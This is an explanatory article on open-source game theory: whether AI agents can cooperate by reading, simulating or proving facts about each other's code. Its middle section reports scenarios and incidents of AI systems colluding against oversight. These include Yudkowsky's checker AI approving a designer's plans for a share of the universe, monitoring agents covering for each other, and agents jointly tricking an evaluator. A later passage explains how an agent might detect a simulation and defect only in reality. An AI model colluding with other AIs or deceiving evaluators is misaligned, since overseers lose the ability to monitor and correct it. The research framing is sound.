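# Whether advanced AI systems could model, simulate or read one another well enough to cooperate

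## Why would being able to predict each other help AI systems cooperate?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. It usually assumes that the parties can't see how the others make decisions. A bidder at an auction, for example, can only guess at a rival's limit. But a program's code is text, so another program can compare it with other code, search it for some property, or run a copy to find out what it does. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the study of such encounters open-source game theory. They also apply it to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws.

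AI systems increasingly act for people and firms, and often deal with other AI systems when they do. One hopeful argument is that capable systems will cooperate where people often fail to, because each can find out in advance what the other will do. Predicting an agent means forecasting its choice in any way, including from its past behavior. Simulating it means predicting it by running a copy of it on the situation it will face. Reading it means predicting it by inspecting its code or its weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network), without necessarily running it.

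### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the first player's points, then the second's.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The first player therefore earns more by defecting in both cases. The same is true of the second player, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

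A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. It is the only one in this game, since any player who cooperates could gain by defecting, going from 3 to 5 if the other player cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the other defects.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, illustrate the game with two charitable funds that each have a last $10,000 to give away. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of their own town at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. But a fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other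 with 20,000, so both end up cleaning streets.

Better prediction alone does not solve this problem. A player who knows that the other will cooperate does best to defect and take 5, and defecting is also best if the other will defect. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that the players already know everything relevant about the game, so no amount of extra understanding or communication helps. It argues that a conditional commitment does help, because one player binds itself to cooperate if and only if the other cooperates. The other player then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates.

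A commitment to cooperate only if the other player does requires prediction in both directions. To keep it, the player making the commitment must be able to tell, before acting, what the other will do. The other player must also be able to tell that the commitment exists, or it won't change how they act.

People mostly get around the dilemma by playing it repeatedly. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, and each round counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. Continuing to cooperate is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$, while defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With these payoffs, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when $\gamma$ is at least one half. But some games are played only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example. The ability to look inside the other player would matter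 most in these games.

### Programs that read programs

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) made the conditional commitment precise by having players choose programs instead of actions. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the text of the other player's program and then cooperates or defects on its owner's behalf. Tennenholtz's example is two programmers deciding whether to open their private disk space to public use. The approach relies on John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare.

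A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this new game, meaning a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by replacing only its own. Suppose player 1's payoff is $U_1(p_1, p_2)$ when the two players submit programs $p_1$ and $p_2$. The pair is a program equilibrium if $U_1(p_1, p_2) \geq U_1(q, p_2)$ for every program $q$ that player 1 could have submitted instead, and the matching condition holds for player 2.

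The simplest program that cooperates in such an equilibrium now goes by the name CliqueBot. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces it back past Tennenholtz to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. In outline it reads:

```
if other_program == this_program:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 1 submits any other program instead, player 2's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects. Player 1 then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both worse than 3. In the original game, a player could get 5 by defecting against a cooperator. Player 1 can't do that here, because submitting a different program makes player 2's program defect.

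CliqueBot does almost no predicting. It relies on the fact that an exact copy of itself must be making the same comparison and getting the same result, and it does not forecast what an unfamiliar program would do. It also does not rule out mutual defection. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) show in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every equilibrium in which the players of the original game choose definite actions carries over to the program game, so two programs that ignore their input and always defect are also in equilibrium.

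Tennenholtz also proved a far more general result, a folk theorem. Folk theorems describe every payoff that players can sustain in equilibrium, and the best-known ones concern repeated games. In any game, with any number of players, a combination of average payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions. First, the players could produce it by some choice of strategies, each randomising independently if necessary. Second, it gives every player at least what that player could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. The proof extends the idea behind CliqueBot. Everyone submits the same program, which contains each player's part in the agreed outcome and a set of punishments for each player. If all the texts match, the programs play the agreed outcome. If one text differs, the other programs punish the player who submitted it.

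In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 point by defecting, whatever the other player does. The theorem therefore covers any achievable outcome that gives both players at least 1 point on average, including some that are far from fair. Suppose both players submit a program that has player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate at random half the time. Player 1 then averages 1.5 points and player 2 averages 4. Player 1 can't gain by submitting a different program, because player 2's program would then defect, leaving player 1 with at most 1 point. The theorem shows that mutual cooperation is possible among programs that can read each other, but it gives no reason to expect that outcome over a lopsided bargain or mutual defection.

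CliqueBot has a more practical weakness. Suppose player 2 adds a comment to its CliqueBot, such as the date. A comment is a note for human readers that the computer skips, so the program behaves exactly as it did before. But the two files no longer match, so both programs defect and both players get 1 instead of 3. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine the same result when someone from a different community writes a slightly different CliqueBot. Conitzer and Oesterheld's two funds would have this problem immediately, since each fund's AI might well contain code about its own causes.

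The CliqueBot result is nearly useless for separately built AI systems, because they will almost never be identical files. Researchers have since designed more robust programs. Some search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, relying on Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what follows when a system can prove things about its own proofs. Another uses grounded simulation, which means it cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent. Unlike CliqueBot, these programs have to predict an opponent that differs from themselves, as the argument that prediction helps AI systems cooperate requires.

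### The argument and the people who make it

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI agents will meet in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each gains by defecting and yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. Since these agents are software, a capable enough agent can find out before it acts what another agent will do, by simulating it, reading it or predicting it from experience.
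3. An agent that can do this can follow a conditional policy: cooperate if and only if the other agent will cooperate with it.
4. When each agent can see that the other follows such a policy, defecting no longer pays.
5. So capable AI agents will cooperate with each other, even in a single encounter with no court or treaty behind it.

Conitzer and Oesterheld come closest to making this argument, though they present it as a hope. They describe funds that run open-source AI because donors demand transparency, and say this makes new cooperative equilibria possible between the funds. That claim is weaker than step 5. They also acknowledge that the theory analyses designers who choose programs from outside. It does not settle how an agent that finds itself facing another agent should reason, or how it would learn to use one of the cooperative programs by itself.

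Most of steps 3 and 4 come from Dafoe and colleagues. They treat understanding other agents and making commitments as separate abilities. They consider one-sided conditional commitments powerful but typically hard to construct, probably because a player has to bind itself to a complicated pattern of behaviour. They suggest that machines might do some of this work through smart contracts (agreements that execute as code) and trusted hardware. They don't predict that AI systems will cooperate.

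*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, contains the boldest version of this argument. Yudkowsky considers a world with twenty superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, that all have different goals, and writes that the natural equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". They could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, but humans would be left out because they can't reason about such code reliably. In one example, people have one AI check another's designs. The designer's hidden goal is staples and the checker's is paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, and the checker verifies the commitment and approves them. Yudkowsky claims that the AIs wouldn't even need full access to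 each other's code, because reasoning about probable versions of it would be enough. But Yudkowsky asserts that superintelligences will have this ability without arguing for it, so the list illustrates step 5 vividly but adds little support for step 2.

Duclaux and colleagues have the same worry about more ordinary systems. Several methods for keeping AI under control have one AI criticise or monitor another. If each of two agents is tempted to report the other's misbehaviour, but both would prefer that neither reports, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means covering up for each other. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to get information for the others. The incidents show that agents sometimes cooperate to their own apparent disadvantage, but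 not that they did so by predicting one another, and Duclaux and colleagues say the behaviour still needs explaining.

Even the more hopeful writers accept that some cooperation is unwelcome. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention pricing algorithms that might collude against customers, and Dafoe and colleagues discuss harm to those outside the cooperating group. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list collusion, along with miscoordination and conflict, as one of three ways groups of AI systems can fail. Hopeful and worried writers disagree about whether such cooperation would be good for people, but both views depend on step 2.

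### What the prediction would have to be like

Program games assume step 2 from the start, because the rules give every program the exact text of its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since in most practical settings an agent can at best question the other system, or knows only which company or model family it comes from. Outside the program game, the argument requires all of the following.

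- The prediction must come to an end. CliqueBot's comparison does, but if two programs each begin by running the other, neither ever finishes.
- It must be affordable. Comparing two files costs next to nothing. Working out what an equally complex system will do could easily cost more than the 2 points that separate mutual cooperation from mutual defection.
- It must be accurate enough. Suppose the other agent cooperates exactly when it forecasts that you will, and that its forecasts are right with probability $a$ whatever you do. Cooperating then earns you $3a$ on average and defecting earns $5(1-a) + a$, so cooperating pays only if $a$ is at least 5/7, or about 71 percent. The bar rises as the reward for a successful betrayal grows.
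- The agent on the receiving end must want it. In a program game nobody can hide their text. An agent that expects to gain from bluffing, or that fears exploitation, might prefer to stay opaque.
- It must concern the system that really acts. Tennenholtz's computer executes the same programs that it lets the players' programs compare. Outside that setting, a developer could show one program and run another.
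- The owners must permit it. Two AI systems might both gain from mutual inspection while the rival companies or governments that run them refuse to let anyone see the code.

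## What happens when two agents each simulate the other?

The most direct way to find out what a program will do is to run it. This takes no understanding of how the program works, which is an advantage with neural networks. As Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large network will output, but anyone who has a copy can run it. A player who wants to cooperate only with cooperators might therefore submit this program:

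```
copy_bot(opponent):
    return opponent(copy_bot)
```

CopyBot runs the opponent's program against CopyBot and makes the move that program outputs. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. If player 2 could read CopyBot before choosing a program, player 2 would do best to submit one that cooperates, which earns 3 points instead of 1.

If both players submit CopyBot, neither program ever finishes. Player 1's program runs player 2's, which runs player 1's, and so on, with each run waiting for the next to return an answer. A faster computer would only add layers to this regress more quickly. Because of the regress, Duclaux and colleagues chose to work with programs that search for proofs.

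The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries to avoid the nesting with two programs that test the opponent on something simpler. The first runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent does. This finishes quickly, but the opponent can read the code of whatever it faces, so it can cooperate with the test program and defect in the real game. The second program copies the opponent's code, replaces every simulation of the second program with the answer "cooperate", and checks whether the edited code could still defect. This works on simple simulators but not on a copy of itself, which contains no such simulations to replace, so two of these programs defect against each other.

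### Cooperating at random to end the nesting

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the regress by adding a small chance of cooperating without looking. The program now goes by the name epsilon-grounded FairBot:

```
fair_bot(opponent):
    with probability epsilon:
        return cooperate
    return opponent(fair_bot)
```

Suppose both players submit FairBot with epsilon at 0.1. One time in ten, player 1's program cooperates at once. Otherwise it simulates player 2's program, which either cooperates at once or simulates player 1's program, with the same odds, and so on. The chain has a one-in-ten chance of ending at each run, so it takes 1/0.1 = 10 program runs on average, counting the first. It goes beyond 50 runs about 0.5 percent of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one simulating it copies that move, and the copying continues up to player 1's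 real program. Player 2's program runs its own chain with the same result, so both players cooperate every time and each gets 3 points.

If player 2 instead submits a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates one time in ten and otherwise defects. Player 2 averages 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 points, less than half of what it would have earned by cooperating.

Occasional defection is harder to deter. Suppose player 2 submits a program that cooperates with probability $q$ when it faces FairBot. FairBot then cooperates with probability $p = \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)q$. The simulated run and the real run make separate random draws, so the two players' moves are independent, and player 2 averages

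$$3pq + 5p(1-q) + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 + 4\epsilon + (3-5\epsilon)q - (1-\epsilon)q^2.$$

At $q = 1$ this equals 3. The curve bends downward, so $q = 1$ is the best choice exactly when its slope there is not negative. That slope is $1 - 3\epsilon$, so two FairBots are in equilibrium when $\epsilon$ is at most 1/3.

The same limit follows from considering a program that defects only occasionally. Each defection against a cooperator gains 2 points, because it earns 5 instead of 3. But FairBot defects in return $1-\epsilon$ times as often, and a cooperating player loses 3 points each time. The loss at least offsets the gain only if $3(1-\epsilon)$ is at least 2, so epsilon can be at most 1/3. With epsilon at 0.4, a program that always defects averages only 2.6 points, but one that defects one time in six averages about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 points from always cooperating. The limit depends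 on the payoffs. In a later note, Oesterheld uses a game in which a successful betrayal earns 4 instead of 5, which raises the limit to 2/3.

Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot responds to what the opponent does rather than how its code is written, so adding a comment to the opponent's code doesn't affect FairBot's choice. The players don't have to use the same epsilon. Oesterheld shows that any two values within the limit work, provided they aren't both zero. CopyBot is FairBot with epsilon set to zero, so it cooperates with a FairBot and fails only when its opponent also never stops simulating.

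Oesterheld compares FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. FairBot does the same within a single encounter, with the deepest simulation serving as the first round. Other strategies for repeated games can be turned into programs in this way and keep many of their properties, but only if they use nothing earlier than the opponent's last move. A strategy that always defects once the opponent has defected cannot be converted this way, because FairBot's one simulation reveals only one move.

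A smaller epsilon leaves less to exploit but makes the chain of simulations longer. At an epsilon of 0.01, a constant defector averages only 1.04 points, but two FairBots need 100 runs each. A long chain can prevent cooperation if a program limits its simulation time. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. Against FairBot, this program can run out of time and defect.

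FairBot also cooperates with programs that would cooperate whatever FairBot did, earning 3 points when it could have had 5. Filan (2026), in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, called this "pretty sad". Oesterheld replied that a program that looks easy to exploit may be part of a deliberate strategy. A player could choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with programs that don't exploit the first. Anyone who exploits the first program would then lose out against the second. But Oesterheld agreed that exploiting naive entries is a good strategy in practice in tournaments, and guessed that perhaps 30 percent of entries do nothing useful. FairBot makes more sense against opponents whose designers have thought about the game.

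### Why a third player breaks the method

With three players, the obvious program cooperates outright with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise simulates both opponents. Each run starts $2(1-\epsilon)$ new runs on average. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, there are on average 1.8 runs in the first layer of simulations, 3.24 in the second and about 357 in the tenth. In the two-player game, each run starts only 0.9 new runs on average, so the chain dies out.

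Most of these three-player simulations never finish at all. Let $h$ be the probability that a run finishes. It finishes if it cooperates at once, or if it starts two simulations and both of them finish, so

$$h = \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)h^2.$$

The solutions are 1 and $\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$. Cooper and colleagues show that when $\epsilon$ is below one half, the probability of finishing cannot exceed the second solution. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, a run finishes at most one time in nine. Raising $\epsilon$ above one half would stop the simulations from multiplying without end, but more than half the time every program would then cooperate without simulating its opponent.

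Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 point to every player and each defector keeps 2 points for itself. Programs that copy a randomly chosen opponent can keep everyone cooperating in this game if epsilon is at most 1/3. Defecting hurts all the other players equally, so no program needs to know who defected first.

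In other games, a player has to punish the right opponent. Cooper and colleagues give an example where player 1 can take 3 points from player 2 and give them to player 3, or the reverse. If player 1 simulates player 2 and finds it defecting, player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or it may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a more deeply nested simulation. Player 1 has to look at both players to tell which.

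### Making the simulations stop together

Cooper and colleagues fix the method by giving every program the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below epsilon. If the count is zero, the program acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates all the programs in the game, including itself, on shortened copies of the list.

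Suppose epsilon is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, so the count is two. Each program simulates all three programs on the list that starts at 0.04, where the count is zero and they act immediately. It also simulates them on the list that starts at 0.35, where the count is one and they act based on that first round. The real programs then choose their moves based on both simulated rounds. Every simulation gets a shorter list than the program that started it, so the nesting can't go deeper than the original count.

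Doing this naively still takes infinitely long on average when epsilon is small, because the same simulations recur in different branches. Each round has only three distinct simulations, so a program that stores its results needs to run an average of 27 when epsilon is 0.1.

Because these programs have access to the whole history, they can use any strategy from repeated games, including those that punish a defection permanently. Cooper and colleagues prove that when epsilon is small enough, the programs can sustain essentially the full range of payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, as well as outcomes where the players coordinate their moves using a shared random draw.

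However, the players have to agree on more than they did with FairBot. Filan objected that the world has many public sources of random numbers and many ways to turn them into a stopping rule. Programs with somewhat different epsilons still halt, but they no longer match a repeated game. The programs also have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers, because the others can't foresee the result. In Oesterheld's example, a thief picks one of 20 targets at random, and the owners can stop the theft only by guarding the right one. The same rule would punish a player for choosing a password at random.

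If there is no shared list, each program can feed its own private list to its simulations. These programs still halt, but the players' simulations no longer match one another or what really happens. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. The other two can prevent this if they each hire a lawyer, and then everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer does not stop a defector.

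Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, and each of the other two hires a lawyer if its own simulations show a defection. Each detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 gets 9 pieces when both do and averages 13 otherwise, which comes to 10.75, more than the 10 it gets from cooperating. Simulating more rounds doesn't help the other two, because pirate 1's program can base its decision on one random number that stays in the list throughout. Punishing pirate 1 by defecting doesn't work either.

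Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no set of programs can keep all three pirates cooperating if the programs reliably halt and learn about each other only by running each other. Programs that compare texts can do it, so simulation is weaker than reading in this respect. Simulation can still sustain the full range of outcomes in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move. The two charitable funds are in such a game, because what a fund gains from its own dollars doesn't depend on where the other's dollars go. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain in other games.

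Sometimes it helps if only one side simulates. In another of their examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can then be fair and return $4, or be greedy and keep everything. Suppose player 2's program doesn't simulate, and player 1's program runs it once and sends the money if that run is fair. Player 2 can then earn $2.25 on average instead of $2 by being greedy a quarter of the time. If player 1's program runs it twice and sends the money only if both runs are fair, being greedy no longer raises player 2's average earnings. Two programs that simulate each other can't just add extra runs this way, because the nested simulations would start to multiply again.

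### Watching one simulation together

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study agents that share one simulation instead of each simulating the other. A device takes both agents' code, simulates their whole encounter and shows the result to both before they act.

A single simulation of this kind does not change the outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the simulated agents have no simulation device of their own, any agent that has watched a simulation knows that it is itself real. Its move can no longer influence the other agent's, so it defects regardless of what it saw. The setup is like playing the game twice with only the second round counting.

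Kovarik and colleagues therefore give the simulated agents the same device, and the agents in that simulation too, and so on. To end the nesting, the device has a small chance of refusing to simulate, say 1 percent:

```
play(agent1, agent2):
    with probability 0.01:
        history = []
    otherwise:
        history = play(agent1, agent2)
    moves = agent1(history), agent2(history)
    return history + [moves]
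```

On average, 99 simulations are nested inside one another. The deepest pair of agents acts first and has seen no earlier rounds. The pair above it has seen one round, the next pair has seen two, and so on up to the real agents, who act last. Only the real agents' moves earn points.

Viewed from the deepest simulation up, this is a repeated game. The real moves come in round $k$ with probability $0.99^{k-1} \times 0.01$, which is also round $k$'s share of the total weight in an ordinary repeated game where each round counts for 0.99 of the one before. Any pair of strategies therefore earns the same average payoff in both games, so the two games have the same equilibria. Kovarik and colleagues prove this for any number of players, so the trouble with a third player does not arise.

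Mutual cooperation is one of those equilibria. Suppose each agent defects if it has seen a defection in the simulations and cooperates otherwise. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1 percent chance of being real, however many rounds it has watched. If it is real, defecting earns 5 points. If it is simulated, the agents above it will see the defection and defect as well, so the real agents will get 1 point each. Defecting therefore earns an average of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 points, compared with 3 for cooperating. This argument fails if the number of simulations has a fixed limit, because an agent that has watched the maximum number knows it is real.

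The calculation gives the agents themselves, and not just their designers, a reason to cooperate. An agent that cares only about the real world has to consider that it may be a simulation whose move the real agents will see. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should assign probabilities when it might be any of several copies. But Kovarik and colleagues show that most of the proposed methods give the same 1 percent, because each copy of an agent has watched a different number of simulations by the time it acts.

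Simulation also allows extortion, because the equivalence with the repeated game includes all of that game's equilibria. In an example from Kovarik and colleagues, one agent insists on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10. If the victim ever defies this demand, the first agent defects from then on. When the simulation device has a 1 percent chance of refusing, the extorting agent averages about 3.2 points and the victim about 2.7. The victim does best to accept, since defiance would leave it with little more than 1 point. Much harsher demands can also be part of an equilibrium.

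Kovarik and colleagues expect joint simulation to help in practice, because players would have to agree to use it and would do so only if they all expected to gain. This protects players from ending up worse off than they would be without it, but the deal can still be unfair, since even the victim in this example does far better than it would under mutual defection. Oesterheld told Filan that he had "very mixed feelings" about folk theorems for this reason. Filan added that players may find it harder to settle on the same equilibrium when there are more of them.

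### Keeping the agents from knowing which one is real

All of these methods work only if an agent behaves the same way in a simulation as in reality. The calculation for FairBot assumed this by using a single probability $q$ in both cases. Joint simulation depends even more directly on the agents being unsure whether they are simulated, because an agent that knows it is real has no reason to cooperate.

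Kovarik and colleagues argue that a simulation could in principle be indistinguishable from reality to an AI agent, because the agent learns about the world only through the data it receives, and a simulation can supply the same data. They also describe a case where this would be easy to achieve in practice. Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does, and they authorise Cecile, whom both trust, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each submits a program that takes the results of the nested simulations and outputs an amount. Cecile runs the procedure and donates the amounts the outermost programs chose. As long as Cecile's computer is secure, the programs cannot tell which of their runs is real.

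Simulation gets much harder if the programs have to pay the money themselves from Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts. Cecile would then have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems, including everything the programs could look up there. A program that spots a flaw in the copy can cooperate in every simulation and defect when the money is real. Kovarik and colleagues think it plausible that the difficulty rises sharply with how much an agent interacts with the outside world.

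## Can agents escape the regress by proving things about each other?

An agent can also find out what a program will do by proving it, much as a mathematician proves that a formula holds for every number without trying each one. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed programs that do this. Their simplest one never runs its opponent:

```
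fair_bot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(fair_bot) = cooperate:
        return cooperate
    otherwise:
        return defect
```

They call it FairBot too, so from here on the simulating program goes by its full name, grounded FairBot.

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Programs and proofs are texts, and any text can be encoded as a number, so "this program cooperates with that one" can be written as a statement about numbers. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, because a proof that the opponent will cooperate means that it will.

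Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither has an instruction to go first. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. None answered correctly at first. Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 computer science students and faculty, and about 95 percent predicted defection after five minutes of discussion.

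### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if a system's axioms prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$, where $\Box P$ means "$P$ has a proof", then they also prove $P$. The system can therefore prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is strange, because the claim seems safe to assert about any statement.

Barasz and colleagues apply the theorem to two FairBots whose code may differ. Let $A$ be "the first cooperates with the second" and $B$ be "the second cooperates with the first".

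1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so $\Box A \rightarrow B$ and $\Box B \rightarrow A$. Anyone can verify this by reading the code.
2. If $A$ and $B$ both have proofs, then both are true: $(\Box A \land \Box B) \rightarrow (A \land B)$.
3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" yields a proof of each: $\Box(A \land B) \rightarrow (\Box A \land \Box B)$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give $\Box(A \land B) \rightarrow (A \land B)$.
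5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove $A \land B$.

Proofs of $A$ and $B$ therefore exist. Each program finds the one it needs, and both players get 3 points.

The regress disappears at step 5, and Critch and colleagues sketch how. Let $C$ be "both programs cooperate". Logicians can construct a self-referential sentence $\Psi$ that states "If $\Psi$ has a proof, then $C$." Suppose $\Psi$ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that $\Psi$ has one, and combining this with $\Psi$ gives a proof of $C$. A proof of $C$ makes the programs cooperate, so $C$ is true. This reasoning shows that if $\Psi$ has a proof, then $C$ is true, which is what $\Psi$ states. So the reasoning is itself a proof of $\Psi$, and $C$ follows. The argument uses one self-referential sentence instead of an endless chain of "A proves that B proves that A proves".

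The same reasoning does not yield mutual defection. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate and defects otherwise, so a proof that its opponent will defect would not affect its choice.

A FairBot cannot gain by switching to defection at the last moment, because a program that did this would have different code. Critch imagines two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms, printing their moves at the same time. If the second program were instead written to print "defect" once the first had its proof, and so collect the larger payoff, the first would read that code and find no proof of cooperation in it.

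FairBot is harder to exploit than grounded FairBot. A program that always defects gets 1 point against FairBot, compared with an average of 1.4 against grounded FairBot when epsilon is 0.1. Two FairBots can cooperate without sharing a programming language or even the same axioms. Barasz and colleagues show that a FairBot whose axioms include "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" cooperates with one whose axioms include "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent", because the two systems have enough in common for the argument to work.

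### PrudentBot

Like grounded FairBot, FairBot doesn't exploit programs that always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw. They give the example of someone with a cold who would rather stay home than infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it doesn't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by going out and spreading it.

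Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

- Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Peano Arithmetic, with the added axiom that it is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

A constant cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with them. Like FairBot, it never cooperates with a defector.

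The second test needs the extra axiom because it depends on a proof search failing. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including that the defector cooperates, so showing that FairBot finds no such proof requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

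Barasz and colleagues also show that a program of this type needs to check how its opponent treats a third party. Both FairBot and a program that always cooperates will provably cooperate with any program that cooperates with FairBot, so a program that checks only how opponents treat it can't tell the two apart. No program does best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

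### How long the proofs may be

FairBot has no limit on the length of the proofs it considers, so no real computer could run it. Critch limits the proofs to $k$ characters, and the agent defects if it finds no proof within that limit. Critch and colleagues renamed this version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot.

Critch had to prove a new version of Löb's theorem for it. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the budget $k$, such as "two DupocBots with budget $k$ both cooperate", and let $\Box_{f(k)}$ mean "has a proof of at most $f(k)$ characters". Suppose the axioms prove, for every $k$, that

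$$\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \rightarrow p(k).$$

Then they also prove $p(k)$ for every $k$ above some threshold $\hat{k}$. The theorem requires $f(k)$ to grow faster than the number of digits in $k$, and the system to be reasonably efficient at checking its own proofs. DupocBot meets the condition with $f(k) = k$, because any proof within its budget makes it cooperate.

A proof about a budget has to include the budget as a number, but even a budget of a trillion characters takes only 13 digits to write. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the budget, so the budget eventually exceeds the proof's length.

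The theorem holds "for a large enough budget" but does not specify how large. Two identical DupocBots defect if their budget is too small for the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that ten characters are too few even to prove that a constant defector defects, while a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, are plenty. Nobody has worked out the threshold for two DupocBots. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem and writes that a good bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

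The two players can cooperate even if they choose different budgets and different programs. Critch proves that any two programs will cooperate with each other if each cooperates whenever it could find a short enough proof that the other does. The limit on proof length has to grow with the length of the opponent's code, and both budgets have to exceed some threshold.

Even if a proof exists, the programs still have to find it. The simplest search tries every text in alphabetical order, and with 50 possible characters, there are about $10^{170}$ texts of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever order the programs search in. If both programs first try the proof that they will cooperate with each other, they finish in a fraction of a second. But that proof depends on how both programs are built, so designers gain this speed only if they anticipate what kind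 of opponent their program will meet.

### When the friendlier program does worse

Critch and colleagues compare DupocBot with its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. CupodBot seems friendlier because it never defects against a cooperator. Two CupodBots also look certain to cooperate, since neither has any reason to start defecting.

With a large enough proof-search budget, two CupodBots both defect. If there were a short proof that they defect, each would find it and defect, and by Löb's theorem this means such a proof exists. They get 1 point each, compared with 3 each for two of the more suspicious DupocBots.

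In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two programs meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever budget they share. DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot". CupodBot searches for a proof of "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, including inside the programs, turns each program into the other, and so turns the first statement into the second. It also turns any proof of the first into an equally long proof of the second, because the proof system treats the two actions alike and doesn't include the payoffs.

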